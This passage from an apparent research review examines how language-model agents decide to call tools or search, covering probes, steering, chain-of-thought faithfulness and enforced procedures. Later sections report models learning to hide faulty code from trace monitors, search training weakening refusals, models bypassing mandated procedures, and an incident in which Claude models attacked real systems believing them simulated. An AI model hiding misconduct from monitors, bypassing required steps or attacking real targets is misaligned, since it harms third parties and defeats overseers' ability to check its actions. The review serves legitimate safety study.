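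In most of the mismatches, the need probe gave the right answer but the model acted against it, often when the probe was very confident. Cheng and colleagues call this a *knowing-doing gap*, but the probes don't establish that the model is aware of its limits. Long expressions with large numbers are harder, so a probe could predict need from the expression's length and the size of its numbers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such surface cues make need easier to read in arithmetic.

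The right angle between the two probe directions is also weaker evidence than it looks for a separate stage where the model judges its own ability. Need and action are only loosely related in the behavioural results, so probes trained on those two labels would probably find different directions even without such a stage.

Steering gave stronger evidence about the action direction. Pushing two of the models along it corrected 94.5% to 100% of their arithmetic mismatches and 66.2% to 99.1% of those on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues didn't steer along the need direction, because nothing in a model's output directly shows whether it represents a tool as necessary. But steering along that direction in the middle layers could test whether it changes the call rate. If it did, the model would probably be using the information about need to decide whether to call a tool.

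An outside controller can use the need probe's predictions, whatever the probe is detecting. Cheng and colleagues forced a call when the probe predicted need and blocked calls when it didn't. Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on new TruthfulQA questions. The rule is a single weighted sum with a threshold, but the numbers in the sum, like the inputs to PG-HAP's planner, are not named quantities.

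Asking the model directly worked less well. When Cheng and colleagues had it say whether it needed a tool before answering, its replies were only weakly related to its actual need. The question also changed Qwen3-8B's decision about whether to use the calculator on 49.3% of the arithmetic problems. This is a reason for caution about methods like MetaRAG, which rewards a model for acting in line with its stated opinion.

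### Why did another study find a clearer signal?

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that probes could predict whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random case where the tool is needed above a random case where it isn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The models often acted against this signal, mainly by calling tools too often. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Both studies found a gap between when a tool is needed and when the model calls one, but they differ on how clearly the activations show need and on whether models tend to call too much or too little.

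Their definitions of need differ. Sun and colleagues had each model attempt a task once without tools, and counted the tool as necessary if the model failed. A problem that a model solves nine times out of ten would usually count as not needing a tool by this test, but would count as needing one about 65% of the time under the ten-run definition.

The tasks probably matter more. Sun and colleagues wrote easy, medium and hard versions. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while the hard ones involved invented places or arithmetic with trillions. Without tools, the six models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones. A probe could score well by recognising large numbers or unfamiliar names. When Sun and colleagues trained new probes on six existing question sets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.84.

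Difficulty level can't fully explain the probes' success, because they also worked within each level, with an AUROC of at least 0.83. But each level mixed 15 kinds of task, and the kind of task could also indicate whether a tool was needed. Sun and colleagues also trained a probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of tool calls, it led to 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the probe trained on the need for a tool. They acknowledge that these results don't rule out surface cues.

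The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable either, because Sun and colleagues gave their probe the activations from every layer at once, while Cheng and colleagues probed one layer and one token at a time. When Sun and colleagues used only a single middle or final layer, their AUROC fell to between 0.84 and 0.93.

Neither definition accounts for whether the tool would help. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) measures this by saving an agent's state, continuing from it with and without the option of further search, and subtracting the success rate without search from the rate with it. In the earlier Rembrandt example, the gain from looking up was 0.15. If the model always fails a question on its own and no available document answers it, the gain is zero, but a probe trained on failure would still recommend searching. The gain is also closer to the value of computation, which is the gain minus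 the penalty for searching.

Sun and colleagues used their probe to write the beginning of the model's response, such as a sentence saying it could solve the task directly. Averaged over the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models, with a drop of 9.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and a gain of 5.2 points in Llama-3.3-70B.

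### Choosing between tools

A reasoning controller usually has more than two options. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool a model chooses when it calls one. They averaged the model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, and used the difference between two averages to steer from one tool to the other. Across all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools, such as from the calendar to the weather, steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors switched at most three pairs.

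Steering at the last layer works much like raising the score of the first token in the tool's name. Four of the tools had names that began with *get*, such as *get_weather* and *get_news*, and steering at this layer never switched a call from one of these to another. The model wrote *get*, then completed the name of the original tool.

Wu and colleagues removed the part of the vectors that directly raises the scores of tool names, to test whether the vectors did anything else. Almost no tool switches remained at the last layer, but 92% to 100% remained at the most effective middle layers. So in the middle of the network, the vectors influence the choice of tool before the model starts to settle on the words of the tool's name.

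Wu and colleagues also gave the user's request to a sentence encoder, which has no access to the model's activations, and it identified the correct tool about as well as the activations did. Reading the correct tool from the activations may therefore show only that they represent what the request is about. The same comparison would be useful for the need probes.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the activations reflect the coming choice or the request by changing the order of the tools in the prompt. The request stayed the same, but the model sometimes chose a different tool. If the activations reflect the choice, a prediction from them should change too. The prediction clearly followed the choice only in Gemma 3 4B, where it matched the choice made with the same order 172 times and the choice made with the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 in Qwen3 4B, and 92 and 80 in Llama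 3.1 8B, which didn't pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

Steering was less reliable with real tools and new wordings, where it made the model choose the intended tool in 31% to 53% of trials. On 20 airline customer-service tasks, replacing the model's choice with the predicted tool changed the success rate by −30 to +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

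The decision to call a tool seems partly separate from the choice of which tool to call. When Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%, the model still used the calculator for 99% of its calls on mathematics questions and the search engine for all of its calls on factual ones.

### The missing study of a trained controller

These experiments locate choices in general-purpose models, not in policies trained with reinforcement learning to choose among answering, retrieving and decomposing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists many systems, including Search-R1, that learn whether, when and how to search. No published work seems to have patched or steered the search decision in any of them.

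Search-R1 would be a good place to start because it opens each query with a marker. An investigator could calculate a search vector in Search-R1 and another in the model it was trained from, then test each vector in both models. If the vectors were interchangeable, training probably adjusted when the model uses an existing signal; otherwise, it may have built a new one. Wu and colleagues' results make interchangeable vectors plausible for tool choice. When they exchanged vectors between Gemma 3 4B and its version without instruction training, predictions from the middle layers kept 78% to 93% of their accuracy.

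The altered document collections from Yang and colleagues could supply the contrasting prompts. Search-R1 stops earlier when several pages repeat the same claim, so an investigator could patch activations between runs with and without the repeated pages and look for the layer where the decision to stop changes.

Decomposition would be harder to study, because a model that splits a question may simply start writing smaller questions, with no marker of when it chose to do so. Representing the differences among three actions also generally takes two directions, whereas a yes-or-no choice needs only one.

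In PG-HAP, the location is already known. The planner's linear layer has the same form as a linear probe, but its output actually selects the action. The difference between the scores for "decompose" and "recall knowledge" is

(*w*(decompose) − *w*(recall)) · *h* + a constant

The first bracket is the direction that separates the two actions. Nobody has reported which features of a question move *h* along it, but one-word changes like those Gong and colleagues used would be a simple way to start finding out.

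## Does the written reasoning explain the action that follows it?

Gong and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning before looking for its tool-call decision. But many agents write a reasoning trace before they act. A trace that reads like an explanation of the action is a faithful one only if writing it helped produce the action.

Researchers have doubted since at least 2023 that a model's written reasoning explains what it does next. Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that misleading cues could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning trace. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short, inserted mistakes and substituted filler text to see whether the answer changed. Both studies tested question answering in models that are now far out of date, but newer work on actions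 still uses the same kinds of test.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) list three things a trace might do: carry out computation that the next action needs, leave notes for later decisions, or describe a decision without causing it. Two other studies from 2026 offer nearly opposite evidence on whether the decision comes before the trace.

### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

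In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models decide first and think afterwards. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. When2Call gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The other benchmark combines two parts of BFCL, one where an available tool can handle the request and one where the available tools don't match it.

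Esakkiraja and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dropped about 5% of the way into the trace, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. They suggest that it dropped because reasoning introduces uncertainty. It could also have dropped because their example traces open by restating the request, and activations in the middle of a restatement may carry less information about the action. The early predictions agreed with those from the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

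They then steered the models with a difference-of-means vector. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 test cases in each direction.

| Model and benchmark | Calls stopped | Calls produced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in just any direction.

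In one example, the user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool controlled the playback volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it had no way to play music and declined. With steering, it wrote that the user wanted the song and the available function was the volume control, so the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Two language models sorted the steered traces into six categories. Where they agreed, 156 of the 161 traces that led to a new tool call either invented support for it, such as a default value that nobody had supplied, or mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steering stopped a call, only 4 of 88 traces fell into those two categories. Most of the others contained long hesitation, a change of direction or a fluent argument for not calling. In one example, a model was looking for a hair salon in Pleasanton. Steering made its reasoning nearly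 three times as long and introduced doubts about whether the city needed a state after it, and the model asked the user for more details.

Some of this difference probably comes from the test cases. The new calls were on requests that the model had originally handled without a tool, so it would be hard to justify a call without inventing a reason.

A made-up argument can still help cause the action. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Steering may therefore have changed the text, and the text may have changed the action. Qwen3-4B's results fit this explanation, because the same vector produced calls on 62% of the When2Call cases with reasoning turned on but only 29% with it turned off. If the early activations had already determined the action, steering should have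 worked about as well without reasoning. A direct test would be to give the steered "baby Shark" trace to the unsteered model and see whether it sets the volume.

### How much could the words of the prompt predict?

A high AUROC before the reasoning suggests an early decision only if the activations predict more than the prompt does. The usual check is a text-only baseline, a classifier given only the prompt's text. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such baseline, and Sun and colleagues report none in their main results on whether a tool is needed.

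The omission matters for these benchmarks because an empty list of tools makes it almost certain that the model won't call one. The BFCL set also joins two collections, so a classifier might learn to recognise which collection a request came from. The text of a request can be about as informative as the activations, as Wu and colleagues showed with a sentence encoder for the choice between tools.

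Even if a probe predicted the action better than the text does, that wouldn't prove that the model had already decided. Anyone who sees "play baby Shark" next to a volume control can predict that a sensible agent will decline, even if the agent works this out from scratch every time. The probe results therefore fit either a model that decides early or one that reasons its way to a predictable decision.

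The activations before the reasoning are also the same on every attempt at a given prompt, because randomness enters only when the model starts choosing tokens. If the model calls the tool in six attempts out of ten, nothing before the reasoning can have determined the choice. Repeating each prompt would show how many decisions were not yet determined when the reasoning began.

### Choosing whether to speak

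In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has accepted a wrong deadline. About 13% of the moments in their dataset call for speaking. Their setup is closer to a reasoning controller than those in most tool-call studies, because doing nothing is one of the actions (as with MetaCtrl's Continue) and because they trained some of their policies by reinforcement learning.

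They used Qwen3-8B, which can decide with or without a trace, and included the text-only baseline.

| What the classifier sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the words of the conversation | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Before the reasoning, the probe beats the text by less than the variation between repeated splits of the data. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide immediately, without a reasoning trace. A probe on that version reached 0.997 at the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text. This shows that the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

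The final probe's score of 0.976 may only reflect what the model has already written, because by the end of the reasoning the model may have stated that it should stay silent. The scores are flat up to 75% of the trace and jump at the end, which would fit a model that writes its decision in the last few lines. A fair baseline for the final probe would be a text classifier given both the trace and the conversation.

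Mendi and Bent tested whether the trace affects the decision by cutting it off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, so much of the effect must come from disrupting the format rather than from losing the content of the second half. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which the untrained model does at almost every opportunity when it has no reasoning.

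The difference of 12.6 points is their estimate of how much the content of the first half contributes. It is statistically reliable but modest. (They describe the filler in one place as replacing only the removed half, and in another as replacing the whole trace. The difference measures the value of the content only if the filler replaced everything.)

### Does a trace make the decisions worse?

Mendi and Bent report a macro-F1 of 0.536 for the policy with a trace and 0.620 for the best policy without one. Their error rates imply that 38 of the 400 test moments called for speaking, which makes it possible to calculate the counts behind these scores.

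| Policy | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't (of 362) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no trace | 37 | 358 | 0.096 |
| Untrained, with trace | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
| Fine-tuned, no trace | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |
| Fine-tuned, with trace | 29 | 226 | 0.367 |

The policy with a trace missed 22 of the 38 moments when it should have spoken, while the fine-tuned one missed 3. But comparing their scores, 0.536 and 0.620, doesn't isolate the effect of the trace, because only the better policy was trained for the task. Adding a trace to the untrained model greatly improved its performance.

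To measure the effect of the trace alone, we would need a reasoning policy that had learned the task equally well. Mendi and Bent tried to produce one by training only the final decision and leaving the model's own reasoning unchanged. They used only traces that had already led to the right decision, so the training contained no examples of the mistakes that needed fixing. The best result was 0.455. Reinforcement learning with a reward for right decisions reached 0.520. None of their methods removed the gap, but this doesn't establish that a policy can't both decide well and write out its reasons.

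### Why do the two studies disagree?

The tasks differ in how much reasoning they require. A model can often decide whether to call a tool by matching the request to the list of tools, both of which are in the prompt. Deciding whether to correct someone in a conversation takes more judgement. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar contrast between easy and hard questions. It compares how fast accuracy rises during the reasoning for a probe and for a monitor that reads the trace. A score near 0 means that the two rise together. The reasoning model R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, where most questions test recall, and 0.012 on the much harder GPQA Diamond. On easy questions, then, much of the trace came after the probe could already read the answer inside the model.

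Another difference between the models is that untrained Qwen3-8B has no useful policy for speaking without a reasoning trace, so it made no sensible early decision for a probe to find until it was fine-tuned. Whether a model decides before it reasons seems to depend on what it has learned to do without reasoning, and could change during training.

Differences in experimental controls account for an unknown part of the disagreement. Mendi and Bent compared moments within the same kind of conversation, because mixing sources had inflated their early probe scores. They also chose which layer to probe without looking at the test data. Esakkiraja and colleagues mixed sources in their BFCL set and reported results from the best layer. However, Mendi and Bent didn't steer their model, and they found a modest early signal beyond the text when they used full conversations instead of three-line extracts.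 Running both sets of tests on one task would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### When does the choice settle?

A model can also settle on an action partway through its reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four directions.

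In the first tenth of the trace, the direction that the model eventually took had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected by chance. In the last quarter, it averaged 0.92. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace. In the 753 traces where Okcu and colleagues found an explicit statement of the choice, the preference had typically settled 523 tokens before that statement. The reasoning therefore came before the choice, but a person waiting for the model to state its choice would learn of it late.

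*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) makes a similar distinction in reasoning about mathematics problems. The steps before the model commits to an answer show real uncertainty, while later steps seem to have no causal influence on the answer.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the influence of individual steps by corrupting one, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleting everything after it. They define the margin as the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one, and calculate

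NLDD = 100 × (margin with intact steps − margin with corrupted step) / |margin with intact steps|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75, and if it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50. On school mathematics, the average score was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so their answers depended heavily on the steps. High accuracy evidently doesn't show that a model uses the steps it writes. On a logic task, Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time, but its average score was −52.5, so corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer.

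Ye and colleagues also report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning steps and then declines. Their results support this only loosely, since by the step counts they give, only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak in that range, and two peak at the last step. Late steps may also score highly because a corrupted late step is the last thing the model reads before it answers. The study used only 100 examples per task and tested older models on questions instead of actions, so it gives little evidence about where a controller's trace stops influencing its actions.

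It also kept only examples that the model answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) proposes testing every trace instead. A program changes one intermediate value in the task and computes the new correct answer, and a harmless rewording serves as a placebo. Leaving out the traces that precede bad decisions would be a serious gap for a controller, because those are often the ones that most need explaining.

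### Does the action follow the trace?

The strongest evidence that agents use their traces comes from replacing those traces. Mouseli and Moayedi built a small file system in which an agent must archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, a background job reports that it has switched a file's lock, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history in its prompt.

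The experiment used 400 saved moments for each of two models and varied the text just before the command. The table shows the share of attempted moves and deletions that involved a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of every file's lock | 32% | 16% |
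| The agent's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots show that extra length isn't enough. Correct information isn't enough either, since the agents often moved files that the table listed as locked. Their own reasoning must also have helped them connect the state of the files to a permitted command.

Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Neither model moved the locked file in any pair when given the original reasoning. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, although the history in the prompt still implied that the file was locked.

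When the lock had changed since the start, the swap still changed what Qwen3-8B did: it moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs instead of 4. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs instead of 7. But that model's reasoning rarely led it to move the file even when the file was unlocked, so the swapped traces contained few plans to move it.

Okcu and colleagues found the same in their grid. When they combined one decision's prompt with part of another decision's reasoning, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction matching the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one matching the prompt. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second-choice direction made it switch to that direction every time when the model's confidence was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the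 choice in 9.6% of cases.

Steering, by contrast, worked no better than a random vector, and each produced the intended direction in 3.6% of cases. This result may differ from that of Esakkiraja and colleagues because the two teams altered different amounts. Okcu and colleagues changed the activations of at most 12 tokens at the end of the trace, so all the earlier text still favoured the original direction.

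### Reasons, conclusions and actions

These swaps show that the action follows the trace as a whole, but a trace usually contains both a conclusion and the reasons for it. If the trace ends with a plan to move a file, the agent may carry out that plan whatever came before. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks, the action changed in just one pair. A stated reason can therefore be wrong without affecting the action, as long as the conclusion is unchanged.

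*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured the two links separately in poker. The agents wrote their decision on a labelled line before acting, and their action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program looked for the decision in ordinary sentences instead, it found differences of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, mostly because agents mention several options before choosing one. Searching a controller's traces for phrases like "I should search" could lead to the same mistake.

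The link between the reasons and the decision was weaker. Wang also had the agents state their chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay (the pot odds) and the rule they were using. In one case, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Its stated rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. It called instead, and described the hand as marginal.

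Misapplied rules like this made up a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. Poor arithmetic would have produced mistakes in both directions, so an unstated preference for caution probably influenced the decisions. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors were misapplied rules.

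The same format would suit a reasoning controller. It could output its confidence, its rule for when to search, and its decision, and a program could check whether the decision follows from the other two. If the controller output "confidence 0.4, search below 0.7" and then answered from memory, something else must have influenced the choice. Passing the check wouldn't prove that the stated confidence caused the decision, because the model could choose first and then generate a number to match.

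A model can also reach a conclusion and fail to act on it. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it often wrote that it would call one but never wrote a valid call. Its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

### Why didn't rewarding faithfulness work?

Mendi and Bent also tried to train a policy to rely more on its trace. Like MetaCtrl's, their training method compares each attempt's reward with an average, in this case over eight attempts at the same moment in a conversation. If the people talking have accepted a wrong deadline and the model stays silent in all eight attempts, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from its mistake. It also learns nothing when all eight decisions are right.

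In the original runs, about 15 of every 16 groups gave no signal for this reason. Mendi and Bent then made the attempts more random, doubled their number and trained for longer, which reduced the share to about 3 in 16. But the scores still levelled off in the same range, so the missing signal can't be the only obstacle.

For faithfulness, they added a bonus:

reward = (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × *d*)

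where *d* is 1 if cutting the trace short would have changed the decision, and 0 if not. They then measured reliance on content with the filler test. The untrained model's difference was 12.6 points. Three runs with the bonus gave 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3, and three runs without it gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0. So no run made the policy rely more on the content of its reasoning than it had at the start, and repeated runs with the same reward differed too much to show whether the bonus had any effect.

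The bonus failed to target faithfulness because a policy can earn it without using the trace's content. For example, a policy could stay silent after any complete trace and speak after any broken one. If 13% of moments call for speaking, it would be right 87% of the time and earn the full bonus each time it was right, whatever its traces contained. The untrained model already tends to speak when its reasoning is missing or disrupted. The bonus also affects groups in which all eight decisions are right. The only differences within those groups come from *d*, so training on them teaches the model only to depend on having a trace, much as PG-HAP's bonus for variety rewarded unusual sequences on easy questions.

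Mendi and Bent suggest basing the reward on tests that control for content. One test could swap in a trace from another conversation, but the policy could still earn the reward by copying the conclusion in the last line, which agents already do. A stricter test would change one stated reason, delete everything after it and let the model write the rest again. If the reason were changed from "the deadline is wrong" to "the deadline is correct", a policy that relied on it should now stay silent.

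## Does a readable policy make the system safer?

Suppose a company replaces a learned controller with the rule "search if confidence is below 0.7, and stop after five searches". An engineer can work out before launch what the system will do when five searches find nothing. Software can enforce the limit, and a log of the confidence at each step shows whether the system kept to the rule. If the system answers too early, someone can raise the threshold without retraining. With an opaque network, software could still cap the number of searches, but nobody could check the rest of the policy in advance or correct it by changing one number.

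These benefits depend on the system actually following the rule, and on the rule covering the decisions that could do harm.

### What does enforcing a procedure achieve?

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested enforcement on standard operating procedures, the written instructions that companies give staff for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods or checking a new business customer. In one condition, a language model received the whole procedure in its prompt and chose how to carry it out. In the other, a server sent each new step only after the model reported finishing the previous one. The server is a controller with a completely readable policy. It is stricter than PG-HAP's table of permitted transitions, because the model never chooses the next step.

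The study covered 15,475 runs with four models and 13 kinds of job. Schabert and Peters calculated three measures from the logs of tool calls:

- *Adherence* is the share of runs in which the model called at least half of the expected tools.
- *Consistency* is the share of those runs that followed the most common sequence of calls.
- *Grounded accuracy* is the share of all runs that gave the right answer and also met the standard for adherence.

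The table shows each measure first with the whole procedure in the prompt, then with enforced steps. The last column shows the change in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Adherence | Consistency | Grounded accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
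| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

Enforcing the procedure mattered most when models could guess the answer. When models checked business customers with the procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of their correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that bypassed it. An ordinary accuracy score includes these runs as successes, but a company legally required to check its customers could not count them. When the steps were enforced, the share fell to between 0% and 8%.

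The three larger models lost some accuracy, and enforced steps cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much to run. Losing autonomy reduced accuracy most in procedures with many branches, where a model that sees one step at a time can't look ahead. Grounded accuracy fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos and by 14.0 points in detecting referral abuse.

The adherence measure is also lenient, since a model that made two of four required checks would pass. It doesn't account for the order of the calls, their inputs or whether the model used the results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, enforcement appeared to lower adherence, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They don't fully trust that result either, because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task actually needs. Enforcement clearly stops models from skipping a procedure altogether, but it may not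 make the stronger models more thorough.

The step records did make faults easier to correct. In a pilot of a customer-service procedure, enforced steps scored 14 points lower than the prompt. The records showed the model considering whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Another AI agent reordered the instructions in under a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

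A system can also follow a readable procedure faithfully and still get wrong results. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse job because a faulty barcode tool made the correct procedure give the wrong answer in 41% of cases. Models with the whole procedure in their prompt scored higher on this job because they worked around the tool, whereas enforcing the steps made the errors more consistent.

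### The rule for when to search doesn't choose the query

The rule at the start of this section determines when the system searches, but the reasoner still writes the query, reads the results and decides what to do with them. Training a model to search can change how it does those things.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) studied how this training affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, much as Search-R1 was trained. Under ordinary conditions, the trained models refused about as often as the originals. Under adversarial testing, their refusals failed more easily and their search queries were less safe. Even under ordinary conditions, one model often sent unsafe queries while almost always refusing in its answers.

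Yang and colleagues attribute the change to the reward, which favours queries that closely match the request because these tend to find the answer. Training on harmless questions was enough to cause the problem. Adding a penalty based on the model's internal activations restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy. The study didn't include the extra safeguards that a commercial product might have.

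Two models could search at the same moments but send very different queries, and a readable rule about timing would not reveal the difference. Someone would have to separately check the queries and what the model did with the results.

### How reliable is the trace as evidence?

The reasoner's trace is one place to look for what it intends to do with a search. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives an influential argument for monitoring it. When a language model processes a token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could have done internally, but this gives weaker assurance. Neither point guarantees that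 the trace is complete, because the harmful part of a plan might need so little reasoning that the model can do it without writing it down.

Korbak and colleagues called this evidence useful but fragile. They cited 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues to warn that training a trace to look a certain way might make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, for example, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it.

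More recent work suggests that training can also repair some of this damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it. They sample several traces for the same prompt and calculate

reward = log *P*(output | its own trace) − log(average *P*(output | each sampled trace))

and then divide by the output's length. Suppose a reasoner makes four attempts at a question and the output is the single token "search". If "search" has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is 0, because the trace made no difference. A second part of the objective penalises changes in which outputs follow a given trace, so that the model can't cheaply invent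 a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to write faulty code and hide the faults from a monitor that read its traces. The new training raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces instead raised detection to just 3.9%. Even after the new training, the monitor still missed most of the cheating. A controller could also earn much of this reward by ending every trace with "I will search", which predicts the action without giving a reason for it.

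Pressure to be brief can also remove information from a reasoning trace. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, another language model's rating of how complete and readable they were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of rewarding brevity and did not always find harm. MetaCtrl differs slightly because its reasoner is frozen. Its commands can cut a trace short, but they can't train the reasoner to write differently.

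Developers have sometimes put training pressure on traces by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses training runs at OpenAI in which the models that scored answers could also see the traces. OpenAI found no clear damage. Redwood Research mostly agreed but pointed out that the tests could have missed a rare change. If one affected trace in a thousand mentioned a wish for power, and the graders marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it without changing its overall monitorability score. The review adds that training on final answers can also change traces, so avoiding direct grading may not be enough to protect them.

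In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In November, however, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they become more capable. It examined how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains, though both are imperfect measures. Better base models and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase control over the trace. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, based on tests that the institute, a British government body, ran on models before their release.

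### How Anthropic investigated its models' choices

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Like Search-R1, these models chose their own actions without a separate controller, so the investigators had to explain an unwritten policy.

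In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this first explanation mainly on the traces, in which Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, even while uploading a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

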